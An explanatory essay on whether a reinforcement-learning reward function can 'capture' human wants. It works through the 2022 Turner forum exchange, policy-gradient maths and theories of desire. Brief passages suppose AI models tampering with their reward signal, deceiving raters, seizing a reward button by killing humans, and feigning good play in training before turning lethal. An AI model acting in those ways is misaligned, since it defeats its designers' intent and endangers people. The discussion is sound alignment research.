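# What It Means for a Reward Function to Capture What Someone Wants

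## The question and the terms it is asked in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The person who writes the rule that produces the score, the reward function, usually has an aim in mind, such as a robot that gets to the loading bay or a chatbot that answers honestly. AI safety researchers often say that the rule does or does not "capture" what its designer wants. The reference page on outer alignment at LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, defines outer alignment as the problem of specifying a reward function "which captures human preferences". A few lines later, the page discusses whether a loss function is "aligned with the intended goal", and then how to convey the full intention behind a request. These may be three different questions.

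In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts on the same forum, objected to saying that a reward function captures what someone wants. The phrase seemed to him to confuse two kinds of thing, and he asked for even a rough account of what it would mean. His objection uses a few terms from reinforcement learning and one from programming.

### Reward, return and their relatives

The usual teaching example is a gridworld, a floor plan made of square cells. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses one with a single goal cell. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are moves in the four compass directions.

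Suppose a robot on a grid can reach its goal in three moves by the direct route or five by a detour. A policy is a rule that sets what the robot does in each cell. "Take the direct route" and "go round by the west wall" are both policies, and a policy can also involve chance, such as a coin toss at every corner. The reward function assigns a number to each step and is usually written R(s, a, s′), where s is the state before the move, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. In this example, the reward is 1 for entering the goal cell and 0 for every other step, and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends at the goal.

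The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually give later rewards less weight, by multiplying them by powers of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns its one reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. The detour earns the same reward on the fifth step, for a return of about 0.66. A robot that wanders for ever gets 0. If γ is 1, which means no discounting, both routes return exactly 1, so the faster route has no advantage. The reward function is the same for both values of γ, so anyone who claims that it captures a wish for prompt delivery has to specify the discount factor.

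When the policy or the world involves chance, we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return over all the ways the episode might go, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest expected return any policy can achieve. When researchers write of "maximising reward", they nearly always mean maximising expected return, not just the reward at the next step.

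The reward hypothesis, as Rich Sutton and Michael Littman formulate it, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to state the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to affirm or refute it.

A loss function also produces numbers, but lower is better, and it scores a model's output during training. For example, a program that classifies pictures of handwritten digits might spread its confidence over the possible labels. One common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the confidence the program gave to the correct label. Confidence of 0.9 in the correct label gives a loss of about 0.11, while confidence of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The same formula can train a program to tell dog breeds apart if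 the pictures and labels are changed, because the data determine the task. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use both reward and loss. They turn the rewards an agent has collected into a loss, then adjust the agent to lower it.

Economists and decision theorists use a third notion, the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The owner of the delivery robot might give 10 to "parcel arrives intact", 2 to "parcel arrives crushed" and 0 to "parcel never arrives". These numbers represent how the owner judges the outcomes, even if no robot ever learns from them. A learning algorithm, by contrast, receives a reward at each step. The two are easy to confuse because a return is a number attached to a whole episode, so it can be treated as a utility function over episodes.

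### Type signatures

In mathematics and programming, a function is a rule that takes an input and returns an output. Its type signature states what kinds of thing the input and output are. "Height in centimetres" takes a person and returns a number. "Tall" has a different type because it takes a person and a comparison group, and returns a yes or a no. The forum post *Enforcing Type Distinction* gives the example of a man of 170 centimetres who might count as short in one city and tall in another, though his measured height would be the same in both.

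Programmers call it a type error when a program uses one kind of thing where only another kind will work. Computing the square root of a surname is an example, and no result could be correct because surnames don't have square roots.

| | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a state | an action, or a probability for each action |
| Reward function | a state, an action and the next state | a number |
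| Return | a whole episode | a number |
| Loss function (for a classifier) | the model's output and the correct label | a number |
| Utility function | an outcome | a number |
| Preference ordering | two policies, outcomes or histories | whether one is at least as good as the other |

Alignment researchers extend this vocabulary from code to motives and objectives. Another forum post, *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, concerns models that have learned to pursue an objective of their own, called a mesa-objective. It argues that a mesa-objective always has a different type signature from the base objective, which is used to train the model, so it makes no sense to ask whether the two agree. The post compares two objectives within machine learning, whereas Turner's complaint was about an objective and a human desire.

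### The exchange of 2022

On 29 June 2022 the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar published "Will Capabilities Generalise More?", a post that collected arguments for and against a claim by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They claimed that once an AI system's abilities start to carry over to unfamiliar situations, those abilities will carry over further than its alignment does. One argument for the claim was that reality corrects a model's false beliefs more reliably than any training process corrects its aims. The post also listed the reply that developers train models on data about human preferences, so bad aims get corrected too.

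A commenter rejected the reply, writing that the loss function is what corrects the model and that "the loss function doesn't capture what you really want". An AI could raise its reward by killing the humans and taking over the reward button, and it could raise its ratings by deceiving the people who give them. A loss function that captured exactly what someone wants would make alignment easier, but still not easy, because a model trained on a good objective may not end up pursuing it.

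Turner questioned the phrase "capture what I really want". "This seems like a type error to me," he wrote, and he asked what it would mean for a reward function to do this. (The commenter had written "loss function", but Turner and the others in the thread used the two terms interchangeably.) He wanted "even a handwavy operationalization", that is, a concrete situation, however roughly sketched, in which the phrase would be true.

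Another participant offered the example of tic-tac-toe from X's side. The reward is +1 when X has won, −1 when O has won, and 0 on every other turn, including one that ends the game in a draw. The participant proposed that this reward function captures what the designer really wants, assuming the designer wants X to win in as few turns as possible.

That presumption needs a discount factor, which the respondent did not mention. X can win on its third, fourth or fifth mark, and without discounting each of these wins returns 1. If each of X's marks counts as a step and γ is 0.9, a win on the third mark returns 0.81, a win on the fourth about 0.73 and a win on the fifth about 0.66, which is the order the respondent had in mind. Discounting also introduces other preferences. Defeat after X's fourth mark (−0.73) scores better than defeat after the third (−0.81). A policy that wins on the third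 mark nine times in ten and otherwise draws has an expected return of about 0.73, higher than that of a policy that is certain to win on the fifth. Somebody who wants to win "in as few turns as possible" may or may not like that gamble.

Turner accepted the example for a simple game and did not comment on discounting. He said he wanted an example from the real world, not from a "Platonic" game, one that exists only as a set of rules.

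The more direct of the respondent's two suggestions was to keep the game but play it physically. In the abstract game, the reward is by definition +1 exactly when X has won. The physical version has a board, a camera pointed at it, a program that checks the camera's image for a line of X's, and a computer memory that stores the resulting number. The number in memory can be +1 even when X has no line on the board.

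The respondent's other suggestion was that people in the real world do not always have a compact specification of what they want. For example, a function could label every possible greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, with 8 bits of brightness per pixel. The label would be the right digit from 0 to 9 if the image is an unambiguous picture of a digit, and X otherwise. The respondent did not know how to implement this function, and a complete table of its values would be far too long to write out. But the function would capture what the respondent really wants from a digit reader, at least for some uses, such as reading text through a camera of that resolution. A smaller set of images whose labels agree with the function would also capture this, as would the training losses that come from that set, but only imperfectly, because the trained model might fit the examples less well than it could,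 or might fit them and still go wrong on new images.

The digit function takes an image and gives its label, as a perfect digit reader would. It does not score a model's output, so by the definitions above it is neither a reward function nor a loss function. To get a loss from it, a designer has to add a formula such as cross-entropy, which compares a model's output with the function's label. The respondent's claim therefore covers both the ideal labelling and the losses that a designer can derive from samples of it.

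Turner was unpersuaded on both counts. When asked whether physical tic-tac-toe still seemed fine, he answered "Hm, no, not really." He also listed facts about the digit function that he thought the phrase "captures what I really want" obscured. The function provides exact gradients (the small changes to a network's internal numbers that would lower the loss fastest) towards the desired outputs. Anyone who had the function could also use it directly as a classifier and get the desired behaviour on every image.

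However, Turner gave two reasons why it would not be safe to "optimize for". First, if the network is flexible enough, many different trained models will fit all the labelled examples perfectly, and some of them will be unsafe. Second, he thought a model would kill everyone if it searched for plans that would keep down the number in the loss register, the piece of memory that holds the current loss. He considered the assumption behind this second case unrealistic.

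He then said that the digit function does not "represent" anybody's desire for good classification, in the sense of having the same type signature as the desire. He also said that it can be "aligned" or "unaligned" with that desire only to the extent that it tends to supply updates that push a learning system towards the purpose its makers intended.

Neither denial seemed right to the respondent, who asked what type signature a desire for good classification has. The respondent presumed that Turner meant more than that a desire should specify how good each label is for each image, while the function gives only the correct one. Turner replied, "I don't know, but it's not that of the loss function!" He thought one could know that two types differ without being able to specify both, and he suggested that some of his values might "bid" for plans in which an AI classifies things in certain ways.

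The respondent also pressed Turner on tic-tac-toe, asking what is wrong with saying that the reward function captures the aim of building an AI that plays the game well in the real world. Turner answered by quoting a definition of outer alignment from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Under this definition, an objective function is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. The tic-tac-toe reward fails this test because some optimal models set the reward to +1 themselves, or show themselves a won game over and over, and never play tic-tac-toe in any real sense. Even if one looks only at training, a deceptive agent could play perfectly there and become lethal after its release.

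By that standard, nobody has solved alignment for tic-tac-toe. Turner called this absurd because the problem does not exist in practice. Training current models on that reward makes them play good tic-tac-toe and nothing else. But if that empirical fact is all we mean, he asked, what does it add to say that the reward function "captures" what someone wants? He thought that rewards and losses change how a model thinks and need not indicate what anybody wants.

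The thread reached no agreement. One commenter did not see why the concept of a reward function should break down in more complicated environments. Someone asked whether finding a loss function that captures what people want was not "literally the alignment problem", with the rest easy enough, and was told that it was only part of the problem, because one would still have to build an AI that maximised that function and not some intermediate target. Turner returned to the phrase in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, where he describes a strategy that begins by capturing "what we want" in a loss function to a very high degree. He calls that step extremely hard and unnecessary.

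### Five readings of "captures"

Turner and his respondent disagreed about tic-tac-toe partly because they judged the reward function by different tests. There is a similar split in work on people and animals. In a 2026 talk on what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in humans, de Font Reaulx described two opposing demands on it. It should provide update signals for learning, which requires something as simple as an innate signal, and it should also be a target, something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. In the forum exchange and the writing around it, "captures" can have at least five meanings.

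1. The reward function is the same kind of thing as the want. Both would take in the same sort of input and give out the same sort of output, so that the one could in principle equal the other, as two price lists can be equal. Turner denied this of the digit function.

2. The reward function ranks behaviour as the want does. For any policies A and B, the expected return of A is at least that of B exactly when the person likes A at least as well as B. Other versions compare outcomes or whole histories in place of policies. The tic-tac-toe example, with its proviso about quick wins, fits here most naturally.

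3. The reward function is safe to maximise. Every policy with the highest achievable expected return is one that the person would accept, even when the policies on offer include interfering with the camera, the program or the memory that the reward comes from. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment is of this kind, and so is the objection about the reward button that began the exchange.

4. The reward function scores behaviour in training correctly, and so produces the agent that the designer wanted. This joins a claim about scores to a claim about cause and effect. Each number that the agent receives in training matches the designer's own judgement of what the agent did, and learning from those numbers yields an agent that goes on doing what the designer had in mind when training is over. The respondent's remarks about a smaller set of labelled digits lean this way.

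5. The reward function is evidence of the want. A stranger who came across the tic-tac-toe reward in a file, together with the rules of the game, could infer that whoever wrote it probably wanted X to win. "Captures" then means roughly what "indicates" means, which is the verb that Turner chose when he summed up the framing he was rejecting.

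## Whether reward and desire are different types of thing

Turner's remark that the digit function lacks the type signature of a desire is part of a longer argument he published in pieces during the second half of 2022. He denied in *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July, that rewards express how good anything is. In October, he distinguished four ways people use the word "loss".

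| What "loss" refers to | Typical sentence | Turner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations that a machine carries out during training | The loss function updated my network. | Keep |
| A mathematical function that people prove theorems about | The loss is a smooth function of the model's predictions. | Keep |
| A match between a function and a goal | I want a loss function that is aligned with writing good novels. | Drop |
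| Something an agent cares about | The agent wants to minimise its loss. | Specify what the agent cares about |

Neither of the two uses he keeps involves anyone's wants. They differ as a physical tic-tac-toe board differs from the rules of the game. When a programmer trains a network to read digits, a computer calculates the loss many times, and these calculations gradually change the network. A mathematician can study an idealised version of the same set-up, consisting of labelled images and the cross-entropy formula.

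An agent that "wants low loss" might care about the number stored in a particular piece of memory, in which case it could overwrite that number. Or it might care about predicting the labels correctly, and weigh its mistakes in the proportions that cross-entropy sets. These agents would behave very differently, so Turner asks people who use the phrase to specify which kind they mean.

To illustrate the use he wants to drop, he imagines someone who claims to have written a loss function perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels. A listener could take this to mean that the machine will compute a low number only if the agent has in fact written a good novel. It could also mean that only the text of good novels minimises the loss in some idealised version of the problem, though the speaker would have to specify the idealisation. Or it could be a prediction that this training procedure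 will yield a language model that writes good novels on request. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, good novels might minimise the formula on paper, but the machine that computes it might be easy to tamper with, and a network trained on it might never happen to produce a good novel.

Turner would rather have people describe how the AI should think and act, and then explain why they expect a certain loss function to produce that thinking. Hubinger calls the description the training goal and the explanation the training rationale.

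One commenter defended the phrase. Suppose a programmer wants an AI that tries to do X, and writes a reward function that depends only on the AI's visible behaviour. The project can fail because the function rewards behaviour other than X. It can also fail when the function rewards exactly X, because the AI does X in training for some unwanted motive. In the second case, any other function of visible behaviour would make matters worse, so the commenter thought it reasonable to say that this one "represents" the programmer's intention. Turner answered that it would be clearer to say that bad actions did or did not get rewarded. That wording is clearer, but it still relates reward to what the programmer wants, because it compares the rewards with the programmer's opinion of which actions are bad.

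### Where the reward enters training

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that a utility function expresses the relative goodness of outcomes, whereas reward "has the mechanistic effect of chiseling cognition into the agent's network". Suppose a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Turner thinks most practitioners would see the reward as a measure of how good it is to have the rubbish put away. He sees it as part of a reinforcement schedule, which strengthens whatever in the robot's network led it to recognise the rubbish, go to it and drop it in the bin.

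The essay also predicts that trained agents will mostly not come to value reward for its own sake. OpenAI has since worked on measuring how much models pursue what their grader rewards, but these measurements would not settle whether reward expresses goodness.

Turner's description fits policy-gradient methods well. These methods adjust a policy directly, without first building a model of the world. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy (the weights, if it is a neural network) and J(θ) for the policy's expected return. The program plays N episodes with the current policy, then estimates which small change to θ would raise J fastest. In the notation of the previous section, the estimate in Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, is:

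∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) · Gᵢ

The gradient, ∇, is the direction of steepest increase as θ changes. π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t of episode i, and Gᵢ is the return of that episode. The update therefore adjusts the probability of every action in an episode, and the return determines the size of the adjustment and whether the action becomes more or less likely.

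The derivation in the lecture notes for CS229, Stanford's machine learning course, shows why the return appears only as a multiplier. The probability of an episode is the chance of the starting state, times the policy's probability for the first action, times the chance that the world moves to a particular next state, and so on to the end. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the world's terms drop out of the gradient. Once an episode has happened, its return doesn't depend on θ either. The program therefore needs the reward function's output but not its slope, and a person pressing a button could supply that output.

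For example, a tic-tac-toe player might learn only its opening move, centre or corner, and play the rest of the game by a fixed rule. Its one adjustable number, θ, gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of opening in the centre. At θ = 0 both openings are equally likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the centre and −0.5 for the corner. With γ = 0.9, the player opens one game in the centre and wins on its third mark, for a return of 0.81. It opens the next in a corner and loses after its fourth mark, for a return of −0.73. The gradient estimate is the average of each return multiplied by its log-probability gradient, (0.5 × 0.81 + (−0.5) × (−0.73))/2, or about 0.385. If the program adds this estimate to θ, the player will open in the centre about 60 per cent of the time.

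What comes out of this training is a fixed rule and the number 0.385. The player takes in a board and gives out a move, and it would go on doing so if somebody deleted the reward function. It never received a reward as input. Nor could anyone work out the reward function from θ. A rule that paid 0.77 for opening in the centre and charged 0.77 for opening in a corner, whoever won, would have produced the same update from these two games. (Some models do take reward as an input. Decision transformers, which treat the choice of actions as a prediction problem, are one family.)

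Programmers often subtract a baseline from each return, such as the average return in earlier games. A win can then make the moves that led to it less likely, as when earlier games returned 0.75 on average and a win on the fifth mark returns only 0.66. This supports Turner's view, since a return of 0.66 doesn't by itself show whether the game went well. But a baseline of this kind doesn't change the average gradient, which is the slope of J, and J compares whole policies by their expected return. Turner accurately describes the right-hand side of the formula, which is a recipe for adjusting weights, but the left-hand side is still the slope of J.

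### Whether representing requires the same type

Turner would need a further premise to argue from types that "reward updates networks" implies "reward functions cannot represent desires". The premise is that one thing can represent another only if both have the same type. He never states it that explicitly. In the 2022 thread, he denied only that the digit function represents a desire in the sense of sharing its type signature.

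As a general rule, the premise is false. A railway timetable is a grid of numbers, and it represents the movements of trains. Decision theory has a case closer to the subject. Preference orderings and utility functions differ in type, and yet decision theorists say that a utility function u represents a preference ordering if, for all outcomes A and B:

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B

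Turner accepts that utility functions express relative goodness, so he cannot hold that a difference in type rules out representation. Representation only requires a rule for getting from one thing to the other, such as the line above. One thing can also be evidence of another thing of a different type, as smoke is evidence of fire. In the 2026 talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx proposed that biological reward signals are evidence about an underlying quantity of basic value, which the mind represents and tries to increase.

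Kumar, who responded to Turner on tic-tac-toe and the digits in *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, pressed him for the type signature of a desire. Turner could say only that it wasn't the loss function's. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the two types are identical, since we can know that surnames aren't numbers without a full theory of surnames. But it doesn't show that no rule could connect a loss function with a desire, because that depends on what desires are, which philosophers dispute. Turner's suggestion that some of his values "bid" for plans does not help him much. Such a value would presumably take in a plan and output a strength, while a return takes in an episode and outputs a number, and it is not obvious that no rule could connect the two.

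Turner doesn't need the premise, as his own exceptions show. Value iteration keeps a table that estimates how much future reward each state leads to. The program repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states, so a large reward in a distant state gradually raises the estimates for all the states on the way there. The agent then heads for the highest estimates. Turner grants that this procedure would send an agent across the world to take a drug if the drug carried enough reward. He also grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with unlimited computing power, maximises reward. In both cases the reward function works as a goal, yet a policy-gradient program can use exactly the same function, with the same inputs and outputs, to adjust weights. The difference lies in what each algorithm does with the numbers, which a type signature doesn't specify.

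The argument that supports Turner's advice is about causes. In policy-gradient training, the reward affects the network only through the updates. Even if someone can read the reward function as a ranking of behaviour, the trained network may not act on that ranking. This is true whatever type of thing desires are. It is a good reason to ask what a reward function will do to a network, but it doesn't give us any grounds for thinking that "captures what I want" is nonsense.

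In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradients, a class of algorithms that includes the widely used PPO. But he had also written that his claim about preferences should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates to the agent's thinking.

Two researchers who co-wrote the paper that introduced mesa-objectives doubted that the dispute was about more than words. One asked Turner to compare two statements. In both, a reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that the model already performs, but in the first it is an objective and in the second it isn't. The researcher could not see what the second statement added about how trained networks work. Turner replied that he wouldn't call reward an objective, any more than he would call a blue cake red. The other researcher said that people often structure reward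 functions as objectives, and that anyone who had AIXI could build a reward maximiser directly. Turner agreed about AIXI but thought it irrelevant, because he did not expect anyone to reach general AI that way.

Usage remains divided. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from people's judgements, defines reward as a number "indicating the desirability of an action or state". In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the "true" reward function expresses the designer's preferences. The agent does not know it and optimises a proxy. By the definitions in the previous section, the true reward function is a utility function. It is not used to update a network, so Turner's account of what reward does in training does not apply to it. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) draws roughly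 the same distinction as Turner, using utility functions to represent preferences numerically and reward functions to provide learning signals. Anyone who makes the type-signature objection first has to establish what the other person means by "reward function".

### Demski's reply

In 2024 the alignment researcher Abram Demski replied to Turner's argument and to a similar one by Zack Davis, who had objected to the idea that a network might "represent" its loss function. Davis gave the example of fitting a straight line to some points by minimising the squared errors. The fitted line doesn't contain a representation of squared-error minimisation, and Davis saw no reason to want it to. Davis also thought it meaningless to ask what a loss function implies apart from the training data, since mean squared error has to be calculated on some data. Demski called their shared argument the type error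 objection and judged it overstated.

Another participant had tried to reconcile Davis with Yudkowsky, whom Davis was criticising. A loss function in Davis's sense takes two inputs, a set of data and a model. Fixing the data turns it into a function that takes a model and returns a number, a step programmers call currying. Suppose the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three, so its total squared error is 0. The flat line y = 1 misses two points by 1 each, for a total of 2. Squared error can rank lines only when it is combined with data like these. On this proposal, Yudkowsky means that combination when he writes of a loss function. Demski thought the issue was subtler than a difference in terminology, but he too took the loss together with its data.

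He described training in terms of decision theory. The examples arrive at random, like situations an agent has to face. The model's output is its action, and the loss measures how bad that action is. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, selects a model that does well in this random environment. If the model reached the lowest possible loss, it would be an optimal policy for an agent whose utility is low loss. Representation theorems would then apply. These show that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. The theorems concern only behaviour, so the fitted line can be optimal in this sense without containing squared error anywhere.

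Demski agrees with Turner that reward functions have the wrong type signature. But he points out that programmers derive a loss from the reward and train networks on the gradient of that loss, not the gradient of the reward. He sees nothing wrong with the type of the loss.

His reply works for policy gradients if J, the expected return, replaces the loss. The loss that a programmer typically writes down, −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) · Gᵢ, has the right gradient but is a poor measure of how well the policy plays. If every game returns 1, for example, this loss can fall merely because the policy assigns higher probability to the moves it makes. J does rank policies by how well they play. A reward function, a discount factor and a training environment together assign a number to every policy, and a person's preferences can agree or disagree with the resulting ranking.

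Demski concedes several limits to this. Even perfect training would guarantee good performance only in the kinds of situation it covers. In other situations, training has put no pressure on the model's behaviour, and designers have to trust that it will generalise as they would wish. Low loss also does not guarantee that a model which searches for plans will search for low-loss ones. Demski agrees with Turner that nobody should naively assume that an agent takes on its reward as its utility function. The other participant, who was sympathetic to Turner's objection, gave the example of an agent that would get a high reward for taking some superdrug but never took it in training. There is no particular reason to expect this agent to want the drug later, even if it knows about the reward. Demski writes that people want some appropriate generalisation, and that the loss on the given data does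 not amount to that.

Suppose a tic-tac-toe player trains only against an opponent who always replies in a corner. Two policies that differ only when the opponent replies in the centre have the same J, even if one plays well there and the other plays badly. Someone who wants good tic-tac-toe would prefer the first. But the designer's own utility function would produce the same tie if it scored only the training games, so the tie doesn't come from a difference in type between reward and desire.

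### Reward as syntax

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, accept that rewards and preferences are different things and build their account on the difference. They describe it using the distinction in linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. For example, "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" and "The neighbour's cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. Abel and Ho ask what a reward of 7 means, or the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4, and answer that rewards are syntax and get their meaning from a preference ordering over policies.

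A reward needs two more things before it can have this kind of meaning. The first is a rule for combining many rewards into a single value, much as a grammar combines words into sentences. The usual rule is the expected return, which combines rewards across time and possible futures. The second is a convention that connects values with preferences, for example that a policy with a higher value is preferred. Abel and Ho compare a preference ordering without these commitments to a set of logical predicates without "and", "or" and "not".

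Without discounting, the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 adds up to 5 and beats 3, 0, 0, 0, which adds up to 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the first sequence is worth 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2 and the second is still worth 3, so the preference reverses even though the rewards are the same. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) accounts for this by defining the preference ordering over episodes as induced by a reward function and a discount factor together.

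In tic-tac-toe, the choice of rule changes what the designer would be asking for, even when the reward function stays the same. At γ = 1 a fast win and a slow one are worth the same, while at γ = 0.9 the fast one is worth more. We can measure the strength of this preference for speed by comparing a policy that always wins on its fifth mark with a gambler that wins on its third with probability p and otherwise draws. Their expected returns are γ⁴ and pγ², so they tie when p = γ². With no discounting, the gambler never has the higher expected return. At γ = 0.9 it does better if it wins more than 81 per cent of its games, and at γ = 0.5 it needs to win only a little over 25 per cent.

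The rule for combining possible futures matters as much. A designer could rank policies by their worst possible game instead of by their average. At γ = 0.9, the gambler's worst game is a draw, worth 0, while the steady player always gets 0.66, so the steady player ranks higher however rarely the gambler draws. Abel and Ho list several alternatives to the standard rule, including risk-sensitive rules and one that uses the average reward per step.

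Even after the rule is fixed, the size of a number has no meaning by itself. Abel and Ho recall a result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a utility function represents someone's preferences over gambles, so does any function made by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. A value of 4.3 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with other values on the same scale.

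This account also addresses one piece of Turner's evidence against the idea that reward represents what people ultimately value. In reward shaping, designers add small rewards for progress, such as getting two X's in a row, though they may not value that step for its own sake. Turner is right that such a reward cannot measure how much the designer values the step. But Abel and Ho note that if the extra rewards have a certain mathematical form, the optimal behaviour stays the same. They treat such shaping as a change in syntax that preserves the meaning.

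Abel and Ho's approach supplies the rough account that Turner had asked for. On this account, a reward function captures what a person wants if, under a stated rule, it ranks policies in the same order as the person does. Whether every such ranking has a matching reward function is a mathematical question, and some rankings have none if rewards depend only on the current step.

The approach does not affect Turner's causal argument. Abel and Ho write about goals that control rational behaviour, whereas a network in policy-gradient training receives only updates. Even if its designer has a definite ordering in mind, the network may learn something else. In part of Bowling and colleagues' analysis, the preferences belong to a designer, who gives a separate agent a learning signal that reflects them. Such a signal can have both a meaning for the designer and an effect on the agent, and neither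 determines the other.

A preference over policies is also not quite the same as a desire. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from desires because a desire may never affect behaviour. A person who wants a good novel may also have no opinion about the policies that could write one until someone works out which policies would satisfy that desire.

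## What "what I really want" refers to

When Kumar asked what type signature a desire has, Turner could not say. Philosophers disagree about what desires are, but each of the main theories implies an answer. The word "really" adds a separate difficulty, because people often want things they would not want if they knew more or thought longer.

### Theories of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make herself a cup. If she can't, she feels the lack of it, her thoughts keep returning to tea, and tea seems to her like a good idea. Most theories hold that one of these effects is the essence of desire and the rest are side effects.

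On most theories, a desire is for a state of affairs. Nora wants it to be the case that she drinks some tea, but that description is incomplete. Drinking a cup soon would satisfy her, though she probably wouldn't be satisfied by drinking one some day. She might also say she didn't get what she wanted if the tea was stale or contained arsenic. A reward function that returns 1 whenever Nora drinks tea would count all of these cases as successes.

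The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In its usual version, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring p about. The belief condition is meant to exclude mere tics, such as a stutter, but the definition still includes some dispositions that aren't desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, without wanting a double fault. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) gives another counterexample, from Warren Quinn. Quinn's "Radioman" turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on.

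A disposition to act is roughly a policy that also takes the person's beliefs as input. A reward function can match it by giving the highest expected return to whatever the person would do, but it would then reward Radioman's habit too. It may also miss wants that no action can serve. For example, someone can want a committee to decide in their favour even if all their policies give the same chance of that outcome. A ranking of policies would not reflect this want, although a utility function over outcomes still could. Defenders of the action theory may reply that this is a wish, not a desire.

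On the pleasure theory, to desire p is to be disposed to feel pleasure when p seems true and displeasure when p seems false. Galen Strawson supports the theory by imagining creatures that can feel but have no disposition to act. They would still seem to want whatever pleased them. However, as the blog post *Pleasure and Desire* reports, most philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue, so combining the two explanations would be circular. The theory also ties pleasure to how things seem, so a son who wants his mother to be well would be pleased by a cheerful letter from her even if it were untrue. A reward function that copied his pleasure would reward the letter whether or not she was well.

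Others hold that to desire p is to believe that p is good, or for p to appear good. David Lewis argued that the first version leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and desires by different rules. The second version avoids his argument, but both have difficulty explaining animals' desires. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet it is hard to believe that they represent anything as good. Judgements of goodness are convenient for building a reward function if they compare options, since the judgement that tea is good does not by itself determine how many points tea is worth.

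The other theories don't fully determine the numbers either. A sleepy parent may be slower to help a child without caring any less about the child's welfare, so anyone who infers the strength of a desire from its effects has to decide which fluctuations to ignore. Some philosophers therefore say that a desire is whatever has enough of these effects, with no single effect being essential. If they are right, there may be no single answer to Kumar's question.

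### Desire as reward

Timothy Schroeder's theory comes closest to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. He argues that the actions, pleasures and thoughts typical of desire have a common cause, the brain system that releases dopamine and drives learning from reward. On his theory, to desire P is to use representations of P to drive this kind of learning. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later wrote that to have an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, is "to constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" as a technical term for whatever triggers the learning.

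Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who matches his partner's step and gets a smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it signified, such as approval. The desire is a lasting feature of how his brain is organised, which causes a representation of approval to set off the signal. It is not the signal, since people still have desires while they are asleep.

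Turner describes reward in training in much the same way. If Schroeder is right, desires also strengthen whatever led to their satisfaction, which makes desire and reward much more alike. Both turn a representation of what has happened into a contribution to learning. On his view, when a designer wants X to win at tic-tac-toe, a win for X acts as a reward in the designer's brain, and the designer can write a program in which it acts as a reward too.

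The match is between the designer's brain and the program's reward function, so it doesn't imply that the program wants anything. The policy-gradient player described earlier need not represent winning at all, and if it doesn't, it has no desire to win on Schroeder's theory.

The usual objection is that Schroeder's theory allows desires without any of their familiar signs. On his theory, a creature that could represent and learn, but could not by its nature move or feel, might want sunny days, even though it would not feel better when the sun came out and would do nothing to bring that about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to accept. Schroeder can reply that desire is a natural kind, whose nature scientists discover, and that it might lack the features people associate with it. This reply makes his theory depend on the neuroscience. According to the review of his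 book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's bolder generalisations are often questionable, and Pober notes that researchers dispute whether the brain structures Schroeder names compute reward.

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong ones. The system keeps track of two quantities, the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects. de Font-Reaulx gives the standard formula for learning from the difference:

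δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

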